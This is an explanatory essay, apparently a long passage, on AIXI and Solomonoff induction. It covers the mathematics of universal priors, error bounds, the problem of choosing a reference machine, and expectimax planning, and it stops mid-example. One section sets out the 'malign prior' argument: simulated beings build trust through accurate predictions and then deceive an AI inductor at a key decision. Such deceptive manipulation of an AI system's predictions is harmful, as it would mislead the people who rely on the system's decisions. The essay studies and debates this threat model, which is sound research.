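# AIXI: the model of an agent with unlimited computing power, and the problems it does and does not settle

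## Why unlimited computing power does not by itself define intelligence

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world, learns about it, and acts to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. No computer can run it, but researchers still use it as a reference point because it defines exactly what one kind of general intelligence would do with unlimited computing power.

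*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a standard introduction, notes near the start that unlimited computing resources would make some problems trivial but not others, which is why a definition of intelligence is still needed. Playing perfect chess would become trivial. So would solving NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles (packing boxes into a fixed number of vans, for instance) where anyone can check a proposed answer quickly but nobody knows a quick way to find one. Driving a car and surviving in nature would not become trivial.

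Chess collapses because its rules settle everything. They fix the legal moves, they fix who has won, and they bring every game to an end, so a short program can list all possible games and work backwards from the final positions to the best move. The only thing wrong with that program is that nobody would live to see it finish. For driving, nobody can write the program in the first place. Its author would have to put down what the cameras may show after each turn of the wheel, how other drivers will respond, and what mixture of speed and safety counts as driving well. As Hutter puts it, "it is a challenge itself to well-define the latter problems", before anyone even looks for an algorithm. (One might answer that physics is the missing rulebook, and that a big enough computer could simulate the street atom by atom. But the simulation needs a starting state that no driver has, and the laws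 of physics don't include a score.)

Hutter suggests AIXI as a definition of intelligence. In a later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that the field keeps revisiting the same questions because it has no agreed definition, and he compares it with set theory before mathematicians settled on its axioms. He anticipates the objection that intelligence is too messy for a formula, and replies that the map $z \to z^2 + c$ fits on one line and generates endlessly intricate fractals. This analogy shows only that short rules *can* have complicated consequences, not that intelligence has a short rule. Hutter makes that further claim for ideal rational behaviour, but concedes that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy.

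### The agent and its environment

The definition uses the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from reward. An agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ (such as a limb movement), and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The observation and reward together form a percept, and the history consists of all actions and percepts so far. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other step.

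A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Legg illustrates the idea with a game in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the winnings, either a dollar or nothing, are the reward.

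Comparing policies requires the expected reward, which is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so "always guess one" has an expected reward of 50 cents a round, against 25 cents for always guessing none or always guessing two. If the coins are loaded so that each lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the better guess. A player who doesn't know how the coins are loaded does best with a policy that uses the history, for example by counting heads and switching guesses when the count gets lopsided enough.

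A definition of the best agent also has to say how much later rewards count. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle with an agent that experiments for 90 cycles, averaging 0.1, and earns 1 in every cycle after that. The steady earner leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the experimenter leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000. The simplest version of AIXI fixes a lifetime of $m$ cycles and adds up the rewards within it. Another option is discounting, where each cycle's reward counts a little less than the one before. If the weight is multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ each cycle, the experimenter comes out ahead only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.991.

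Suppose the agent knows its environment completely. With finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime, it has only finitely many ways to behave, and Hutter points out that one can find the best by checking them all. He adds that the assumption of a fully known, deterministic environment has "trivialized everything". This is the chess case again. Apart from the question of the score, the driver's position is different because the driver has to find out what the environment is.

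### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

An agent in an unknown environment can keep a list of hypotheses about it and adjust its confidence in each as percepts arrive. Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the adjustment. For a hypothesis $h$ and data $D$,

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the weight of $h$ before the data come in, and $P(D \mid h)$ is how probable the data would be if $h$ were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis on the list so that the new weights add up to one.

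Legg gives the example of a coin that has two heads, two tails, or one of each, with each possibility starting at weight 1/3. Four tosses give four heads. This result is certain with a two-headed coin, has a probability of 1/16 with a fair coin, and is impossible with a two-tailed coin. Bayes' rule then gives weights of 16/17 for two heads, 1/17 for a fair coin and 0 for two tails. To predict the fifth toss, the agent averages the predictions of all the hypotheses by their weights, without having to choose the most likely one, and gets a probability of 33/34 for another head.

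Bayes' rule needs a prior and doesn't supply one. If every hypothesis gets equal weight, the probabilities depend on how the hypotheses are listed. In Legg's example, a coin may be heads-biased, tails-biased or fair, so "fair" gets 1/3. If the two biases are combined into one hypothesis, "fair" gets 1/2, though the coin hasn't changed. Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, because infinitely many copies of the same positive number cannot sum to 1. The agent also can't safely rule out hypotheses that look silly, because a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent later observes.

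Long before Bayes, Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the data, and William of Ockham's razor favoured the simplest. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, the next odd number. The formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ fits the four given terms just as well, but it continues with 33. Most people feel that the second hypothesis deserves much less weight than the first, but a mathematical definition needs a numerical measure of simplicity rather than a feeling about it.

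### Programs and their lengths

The number comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed, finite table of rules. Every step-by-step procedure that anyone has found can run on such a machine. A *universal* Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine, called a program, from its tape and imitates that machine. Legg notes that an ordinary computer would be equivalent to a universal machine if it had infinite memory and never broke down, so a reader can picture a laptop.

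A program is a string of bits, and a string of bits has a length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes the universal machine $U$ print $x$ and stop:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

The same measure works for endless sequences, except that the program need not stop. One short line of code prints the digit 1 forever, whereas Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. A typical record of coin tosses has no program much shorter than the record itself. The value depends on the reference machine, which is the universal machine used to measure program length. However, any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed preamble, so changing the machine changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant that is the same for all $x$. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh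 the differences in complexity between short ones.

There is no general method for computing $K$. To know that a program is the shortest that prints $x$, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those will still be running. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell in every case whether a running program will eventually stop (the halting problem). One can run all the shorter programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest so far that has printed $x$ and stopped. This length never increases and eventually reaches $K(x)$, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

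Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, each of which reads the tape that the other writes and has a private work tape. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that the environment might be running. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, drops those that contradict the history, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs.

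### Too slow, uncomputable, undefined

"A computer can't do that" may mean several things, and it is hard to classify AIXI without separating them. Perfect chess is *too slow*, meaning that a correct program exists and a fast enough machine would finish running it. Kolmogorov complexity is *uncomputable*. Its definition gives every string one exact value, but no program can return that value for all strings, however fast the machine or long the wait. Driving well, as Hutter remarks, is *undefined*. Nobody has stated precisely what a correct answer would be, so a faster machine would not help, and nobody could prove the problem uncomputable either.

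AIXI is uncomputable, so "unlimited computing power" has to mean more than a very fast machine running for a very long but finite time. AIXI's actions are limit computable, which means that some program produces a series of answers that converges to the right action, though nobody can ever tell how close it has come. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". He had remarked that a definition was missing, so by his own standard this is not a failure.

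However, AIXI supplies only part of the missing definition. The driver lacked both a description of the environment and a statement of what counts as driving well. AIXI considers every program that might describe the environment. But it assumes that a suitable reward for driving well arrives in each cycle, and somebody or something still has to send that reward.

### From 1964 to the 2024 textbook

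The weighting of programs by length goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that historians generally treat as the birth of AI. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print them. The paper was exploratory. It put forward four models, left it uncertain whether the first was equivalent to the others, and by its own account contained few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov came to similar ideas independently in 1963 and 1964. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, few people noticed Solomonoff's publications until Kolmogorov began referring to them in 1968, and the complexity measure has kept Kolmogorov's name even though Solomonoff got there first. Hutter sees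 a wider pattern in this neglect: AI bet on logic early, and the advocates of probability couldn't compete. (He admits that his version of the history is a caricature.)

Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence it cannot influence. Hutter extended it to agents whose actions change what happens next. He described this extension in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and in a later book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005).

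Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote his 2008 thesis partly because non-mathematicians found the existing accounts hard to digest. He judged that attempts to scale the theory down had not yet produced a practical algorithm that the mainstream adopted, and that it was mainly useful for studying the properties of very intelligent machines mathematically. The current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, who describe it as both a prequel to the 2005 book, with a much gentler introduction to the prerequisites, and a sequel that covers twenty years of further results.

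Hutter's abstract for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* makes the boldest claim for the theory, that it "reduces the conceptual problems to pure computational ones". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are physically part of the world they reason about, accepts AIXI as a good model of an agent outside its world but calls the agent inside it "confusing". AIXI thus marks the border between problems for which we could write down a correct procedure if computing power were unlimited and problems for which we wouldn't know what to write even then.

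## Solomonoff induction, or predicting by weighing every program

To choose an action, AIXI has to predict what its environment will send. In the simplest prediction task, which involves no actions, a source emits 0s and 1s one at a time, and a predictor gives a probability for each symbol before seeing it. Weather readings and share prices fit this form once encoded in bits. Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' rule to this task, treating every program as a hypothesis.

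### Adding up the programs

For this purpose the reference machine $U$ reads its program bit by bit from left to right and writes its output the same way, without ever going back to erase. It may go on printing forever. The Solomonoff prior of a finite string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum leaves out programs with surplus bits at the end. If the first ten bits of a program already make the machine print $x$, those ten bits count once and their extensions don't count again.

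Suppose someone fills the machine's input tape by tossing a fair coin. The tosses spell out a given program of length $\ell$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine prints something that starts with $x$. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the formula builds in two assumptions. A string gets more weight if short programs print it, and also if many programs do.

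Prediction then takes a ratio of two such sums:

$$M(0 \mid x) = \frac{M(x0)}{M(x)}.$$

The denominator is the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far, and the numerator is the total weight of those that also print a 0 next. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that each give the data a probability of either one or zero.

Imagine a machine with only three programs:

| Length in bits | Output | Weight |
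|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0000 0000 … | 8/32 |
| 4 | 0101 0101 … | 2/32 |
| 5 | 0001 0001 … | 1/32 |

After a first symbol of 0, all three programs remain, and their weights add up to 11/32. The first and third programs print another 0, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 9/11. If it is 0, that rules out the second program. The other two both print 0 as the third symbol, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 1. With the full prior, this probability would always be below 1, because some of the infinitely many other programs print a 1 there. After 000, the two remaining programs print different symbols, and the probability of another 0 is 8/9. If a 1 comes instead, only the third program remains, and the predictor predicts that 0001 will repeat forever.

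Because there are infinitely many programs, they can't all have equal weight, and there must be some preference for short ones. At most a thousand programs can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so every program beyond some length must weigh less than that. But this argument doesn't establish the much more specific rule of halving the weight with each extra bit, since it also allows a prior that favours million-bit programs over ten-bit ones, as long as the weights fall after that.

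### Programs that fall silent

Ordinary probabilities satisfy $P(x) = P(x0) + P(x1)$, because some symbol has to come next. The Solomonoff prior guarantees only $M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1)$, which makes it a semimeasure. The missing weight belongs to programs that print $x$ and then nothing more. If the example had a fourth program, three bits long, that printed 00 and then computed forever without printing again, that program would have weight 4/32. $M(00)$ would then be 13/32, but $M(000)$ and $M(001)$ would add up to only 9/32. After 00, the predictor would assign 9/13 to a 0 and nothing to a 1, leaving 4/13 unassigned. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can find and remove all such programs in advance.

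Neth regards this as a real difficulty for a Bayesian. Someone whose probabilities don't add up to 1 can accept bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss (a "Dutch book"). One repair is to rescale the probabilities at each step, which would turn 9/13 into 1 in the example. Another is to count the missing 4/13 as the probability that the sequence ends there. Rescaling makes the prior even harder to compute, but neither repair affects the main results below.

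### The same prior as a mixture

The programs so far print definite sequences, which seems a poor way to describe a loaded coin. An equivalent definition brings chance in directly. Let $\nu$ range over all *lower semicomputable* semimeasures. These are the probability rules for which some program produces, for every string, a series of estimates that never decreases and converges to the right value. The universal mixture is

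$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the estimates for $\nu$. This sum agrees with Solomonoff's up to a constant factor, and a suitable choice of weights makes the two exactly equal. The reason is that a program for the universal machine can begin with a description of $\nu$ and continue with random bits, which the machine converts into symbols with the frequencies that $\nu$ prescribes.

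The mixture includes semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than one, because no program can list all the computable probability rules and nothing else. Doing so would require determining which candidates eventually stop producing output. A program can list the wider class of semimeasures, and the mixture itself belongs to that class.

Now throw away every term of the mixture except one. All the terms are positive or zero, so for any $\mu$ in the class and any string $x$,

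$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This property is called dominance. The mixture gives every string, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The fraction depends only on how complex $\mu$ is.

### Why the errors run out

The first case is a source that follows a program $p$ of length $\ell$ without any randomness. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the first $n$ symbols is $M(x_1 \ldots x_n)$. This product never falls below $2^{-\ell}$, because $p$ always stays in the sum that defines $M$. Whenever the predictor gives the wrong symbol a higher probability, the right one has a probability of at most 1/2, which at least halves the product. This can happen at most $\ell$ times. If a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence, a predictor that always chooses the more probable symbol makes at most 1,000 mistakes.

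In the three-program example, suppose the source repeats 0001. After the opening 0, the predictor assigns the next three symbols probabilities of 9/11, 1 and 1/9, and every later symbol a probability of 1. The product of these probabilities is 1/11, which is the third program's share of the starting weight. The predictor makes one mistake, on the fourth symbol.

For a source with chance in it, let $\mu$ be the true probability rule. Dominance limits the ratio $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ to $2^{K(\mu)}$, so its natural logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and here it splits into one term for each symbol. The expected value of each term, given the symbols before it, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The squared differences between predicted and true probabilities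 are no larger than this divergence. If $S$ is their expected total over the whole sequence, then

$$S \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The limit does not grow with the length of the sequence, so the errors have a finite sum even if the sequence never ends. They must therefore shrink towards zero, and the predictions converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences whose total probability under $\mu$ is zero.

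A good predictor of a random source still guesses wrong, so its mistakes need a comparison. Let $E$ be the expected number of mistakes made by someone who knows $\mu$ and always bets on the likelier symbol, and let $E_\xi$ be the same number for someone who bets according to the mixture. The two differ only in rounds where they bet on different symbols. If the true probabilities in such a round are $\tfrac12(1+\delta)$ and $\tfrac12(1-\delta)$, the wrong bet adds $\delta$ to the expected mistakes. But the mixture can prefer the wrong symbol only if its squared differences from the truth come to at least $\delta^2/2$. The two bettors' chances of a mistake in that round add up to one. Summing over all rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

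$$(E_\xi - E)^2 \le 2S\,(E_\xi + E),$$

and solving for $E_\xi$ gives

$$E_\xi \le E + S + \sqrt{4ES + S^2}.$$

For a fixed source, this is $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, so the number of extra mistakes grows no faster than the square root of the number of unavoidable ones. Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and its description takes 100 bits. Over a million tosses, someone who knows the coin expects to make about 333,000 mistakes, and the mixture is expected to make at most about 9,700 more, or 3 per cent. Over a hundred million tosses, the limit on the excess falls to 0.3 per cent.

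Hutter cites similar guarantees for any finite alphabet and any way of scoring predictions with bounded losses. He adds that no other predictor does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. He concludes that "the problem of sequence prediction possesses a universally optimal solution". That is a strong claim about a problem that philosophers have argued over since David Hume asked what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. The theorems answer Hume only if we assume that the source belongs to the class in the mixture. This assumption is weak by the standards of statistics, since the class includes every source that a program could simulate. Whether the rest of the claim holds depends on what the constants in the guarantees contain.

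### Which machine?

Every probability in the example depends on the reference machine. Suppose another machine swaps the lengths of the first and third programs, so that repeating 0001 takes two bits and printing only zeros takes five. After 000, the probability of another 0 falls from 8/9 to 1/9, even though both predictors have seen the same data and follow Solomonoff's rule.

Neth connects this with a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "All emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "All emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The first claim looks simpler to us because "green" is a basic word of our language, but the second would look simpler in a language where "grue" was basic. Universal machines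 likewise differ in their basic operations, so any strange pattern has a short program on some "gruesome" machine. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai finds it confusing that a supposed formalisation of Ockham's razor has a free parameter, the choice of machine, and wonders whether complexity is subjective.

The usual reply is that the predictions converge. If a preamble of $c$ bits lets machine $U$ imitate machine $U'$, then $M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c} M_{U'}(x)$ for every string. This dominance also holds in the other direction, with another constant. Neth shows that, after rescaling, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then applies, so all the predictions of two priors related in this way almost surely converge. In the swapped example, the predictions agree after one more 0, because it removes the 0001 program from both lists.

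However, the theorem does not fix how long agreement takes. One machine gives a high probability to a switch to 1s after three zeros, another to a switch after a million, and for any finite amount of data there is a machine that puts the switch later still. A defender can answer that the machines people use can imitate one another with short preambles, and that real data soon outweigh the effect of those preambles. This seems right for ordinary programming languages, but it relies on a judgement about which machines are natural, and the prior was meant to replace such judgements with a calculation. A bad choice of machine causes a pure predictor to make only a limited number of mistakes, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a bad prior can make an acting agent misbehave drastically.

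Neth's own objection is that the convergence reply conflicts with another standard reply, which is that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable but has computable approximations. Any approximation $p$ that someone could use for predictions would have to be a computable probability rule, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct a sequence that defeats any such rule. The sequence starts with 0, and each later symbol is the one $p$ considers less likely, or 0 if $p$ considers both equally likely. This sequence is computable because $p$ is. But $p$ gives each symbol after the first at most an even chance, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, while the Solomonoff prior gives it a positive weight because a program prints it.

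So every computable approximation fails to predict some computable sequence, and two approximations can fail on different ones. Neth gives an extreme example with two simple priors. The first assigns probabilities as if every sequence came from tosses of a fair coin, and Putnam's recipe for defeating it produces 0000…. The second is also computable and gives that sequence a probability of 1. After a million zeros, the first prior still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it 1. Neth also draws on a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that when one prior gives zero probability to something that another gives a positive probability, the second must give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

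Defenders of Solomonoff induction must therefore either use approximations and lose the guarantee that the choice of machine stops mattering, or keep the guarantee for an ideal that no scientist or AI system can use. Allowing only approximations that agree on what is impossible would restore convergence, but it would also rule out some computable sequences in advance, which the prior was meant to avoid. A referee suggested to Neth that the Solomonoff prior could be a person's real prior, with approximations used only to calculate and report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent, whose behaviour follows some computable rule, can hold an uncomputable prior.

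The dilemma is sound as far as guarantees go, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations would disagree about emeralds, or about anything else people want to predict. A weaker guarantee also survives if one limits the list to programs below a certain length and running time. The same derivation then shows that the predictor does almost as well as any program on that list, with an excess error that depends on that program's length. But the source must now be assumed to be computable within those limits, which is a substantive assumption about the world that changes with the limits chosen.

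### Programs with inhabitants

Some short programs simulate whole universes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worried in a 2016 blog post that intelligent beings inside those universes might deliberately bias the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument step by step.

The prior gives less weight to longer programs, but a program's running time doesn't affect its weight. To predict what a certain person will type next, a program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then read off the keystrokes. It could also run a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. A program that simulates our whole universe may well be shorter than one that simulates only the room, because the early universe could be easier to describe than a room with a person in it. Most of that program's length would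 go to locating one keyboard in all of space and time.

A universe with inhabitants might be very cheap by comparison. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. He allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to report the state of some cell at regular intervals. To be safe, he widens the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000. He guesses that the data behind any important decision would contain at least a million bytes. (Nobody has exhibited an 8-byte pattern that leads to intelligent life, so this is an informed guess about an upper limit.)

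The inhabitants could discover that their physics is simple and infer that a short program runs their world. Whatever they write into its simplest output channels would carry noticeable weight in the Solomonoff prior. If they wanted influence elsewhere, they could look for places where someone relies on the prior for an important decision. They could send out accurate predictions of the data there until the decision arrives, and then send whatever serves their purposes.

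For this to work, their program must compete with the one that describes our universe and points to the keyboard. Xu thinks it can, because the inhabitants don't need to predict equally well everywhere. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine on which their program is short, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions gives the inhabitants an advantage of between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this advantage as an "anthropic update", because the inhabitants can take into account that somebody is feeding the data to a Solomonoff inductor, and the inductor can't do this on its own.

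A program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that just predicts well, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The program contains only physical laws and a starting pattern, and the plan to cheat develops as it runs. Xu argues that rival civilisations might not cancel each other out, because weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe might dominate any given decision.

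The blogger nostalgebraist makes a more serious objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The inhabitants live inside a program, so they can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study people who use some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run an entire universe before it prints anything useful is extremely slow. The inhabitants therefore have little influence on the priors they can compute, though they can influence the Solomonoff prior. A commenter replied that good guesses may be enough, since an expert on a government panel can work out how to seem more trustworthy than the others without building a copy of the government. Nostalgebraist was not satisfied, arguing that small approximation errors can change the whole character of a self-referential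 problem.

*Some problems with making induction benign* casts doubt on whether a penalty on running time would also remove the threat, because a hypothesis could use brief, abstract reasoning about what such beings would do, without simulating their universe in full.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, was sceptical at first but came to accept part of the argument. The post quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that the two universes share the same laws. Both programs need those laws, but the program for the real Earth adds our starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the program for a simulated Earth adds the other universe's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The two programs could be close in length, in which case a civilisation that ran a trillion simulations would outweigh the original. Without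 Wei Dai's simplification, Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether the physics of the other universe takes more bits to describe than the pointer to our planet, and finds no clear answer. He is more confident that Solomonoff induction is vulnerable to the argument because it doesn't assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, and so gives too low a probability to its data coming from a machine on an inhabited planet. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, considers the Solomonoff part of the argument inessential.

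The error bounds hold even if Christiano is right. Every false prediction lowers the weight of the inhabitants' program, and the total error still can't exceed the limit set by the complexity of the true source. But the bounds treat all mistakes alike and don't restrict when they occur. A program could predict perfectly for a century, then use the weight it has gained to sway one decision with a false prediction. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, a commenter who had argued this point offered "maybe" 400 dollars for a post explaining why the bounds would rule this out. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power to spare, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit.

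## Expectimax planning and the definition of AIXI

A predictor sees the correct symbol even when it guesses wrong, because its guess doesn't affect which symbol comes next. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it always pulls the left lever of a slot machine, it never finds out what the right lever would have paid. Its predictions for the left lever can become perfect while its beliefs about the right lever don't change.

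Leike proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of the future reward from the policy it follows converges to the true value, provided that its prior gives the true environment some weight. The theorem does not cover other policies. One of them might earn far more reward, but an agent that underrates it may never try it and so never discover the mistake. Actions also take longer to evaluate than predictions. A prediction can be checked as soon as the next symbol appears, while an action may help or harm the agent a thousand cycles later. An agent therefore needs hypotheses about what would follow each of its possible actions, and a rule for choosing among those actions.

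### Environments that respond to actions

Let $e_k$ stand for the percept $o_k r_k$ in cycle $k$. A hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment gives a number

$$\nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t),$$

which is the probability that the environment returns the percepts $e_1 \ldots e_t$ if the agent sends the actions $a_1 \ldots a_t$.

This probability must not depend on later actions. For example, Monday's lottery numbers can't depend on which ticket the agent buys on Tuesday. Formally, if two action sequences agree up to cycle $t$, the first $t$ percepts must have the same probability under both. A hypothesis that meets this condition is called *chronological*. An environment that is a program meets it automatically, because the program has to write its percept before the agent writes the next action.

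Some programs stop answering, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than one, as they do in Solomonoff induction. For every next action $a_{t+1}$, the hypothesis has to satisfy only

$$\nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_t) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_1 \ldots e_{t+1} \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_{t+1}).$$

A hypothesis with both properties is a chronological semimeasure. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent's cycles end when it stops receiving percepts.

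The double bar in the notation separates percepts from actions. The hypothesis gives probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which the agent chooses. With two levers, the probabilities of the payouts add up to 1 for each lever, so adding over both levers gives 2. For this reason, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI's mixture is not a semimeasure over whole histories of actions and percepts. Because actions have no probabilities, the agent also learns nothing about the machine from pulling a lever until the payout arrives.

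### Planning in a known environment

Suppose first that the agent knows the true environment $\mu$, including the probabilities of any chance events in it. Hutter calls the agent that then maximises its expected reward AIμ, or AImu. It finds its best action by working backwards from the end of its lifetime. Let $V(h)$ be the reward that the agent can expect after history $h$ if it acts as well as possible from there on. After the last cycle $m$, this is 0. At any earlier point,

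$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\,r + V(h\,a\,e)\,\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward in percept $e$ and $h\,a\,e$ is the history extended by one cycle. The sum averages over everything the environment might send, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. Applying the equation to its own right-hand side again and again gives a tree in which maxima and averages alternate, hence the name expectimax. (Chess programs use a similar method, minimax, in which the alternate steps assume the opponent's best reply instead of an average.) The tree grows quickly. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, there are about a trillion paths through the first 20 cycles.

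Hutter uses a series of chess games, in which only a win earns a reward, to show why the agent has to look far ahead. To maximise its total reward, the agent must win as many games as possible, as fast as possible. An agent that maximised only the next reward would play very badly, because almost no move wins a game immediately. Rewarding it for captured pieces would hardly help, since it would take a pawn even if that meant losing its queen on the next move.

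### From AImu to AIXI

AIXI plans in the same way but does not know $\mu$. In its place it uses all the programs that might be running the environment, weighted by length. Hutter writes the whole definition in one line. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

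The formula is easiest to read from the right. The condition $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ selects the programs $q$ that make the reference machine $U$ print exactly these percepts when the agent sends these actions. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ are the real history, and those from cycle $k$ onwards are one possible future. The rightmost sum is the total weight of the programs that fit both.

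The square brackets contain the reward the agent would collect in that future. The formula multiplies this reward by the weight and adds over all percepts to get an average, and takes maxima to choose the actions, as in AImu's tree. The first maximum has "arg" in front of it because AIXI needs the action with the best score, not the score itself. The surviving weights add up to less than 1, but Hutter doesn't divide by their total because that would scale every action's score by the same factor and leave the best action unchanged.

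Bayes' rule doesn't appear as a separate step either. The condition under the last sum excludes any program that contradicts the real history. In each branch of the tree, it also excludes programs that contradict the imagined part of that branch, so the plan already accounts for what the agent would learn along the way.

The second form of the definition groups the programs into environments. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, and define the universal mixture as

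$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_1 \ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_m).$$

AIXI's action is then

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr]\; \xi(e_1 \ldots e_m \,\|\, a_1 \ldots a_m).$$

As with the Solomonoff prior, a suitable choice of weights makes the two forms equivalent, and both cover environments that involve chance. The mixture form shows the relation to AImu more clearly, since replacing $\xi$ with $\mu$ gives AImu. The "XI" in AIXI is the Greek letter $\xi$ spelled out.

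Both formulas leave out some rewards when an environment can stop responding. A program that gives a reward of 1 in the next cycle and then stops responding never completes a path to cycle $m$, so it contributes nothing to the score, not even that 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, note that with an endless horizon this amounts to planning only for the case in which the agent survives forever. They prefer the step-by-step equation for $V(h)$ with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$, which counts each reward as it arrives. This equation agrees with the formulas if no environment ever stops responding.

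### Two levers

For example, suppose the agent can pull lever L or lever R, and only two programs are candidates for its environment. In both, L always gives a reward of 0.4. R always gives 0 in environment A, whose program is 2 bits long, and 1 in environment B, whose program is 4 bits long. The weights of A and B are 1/4 and 1/16, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling them to add up to 1.

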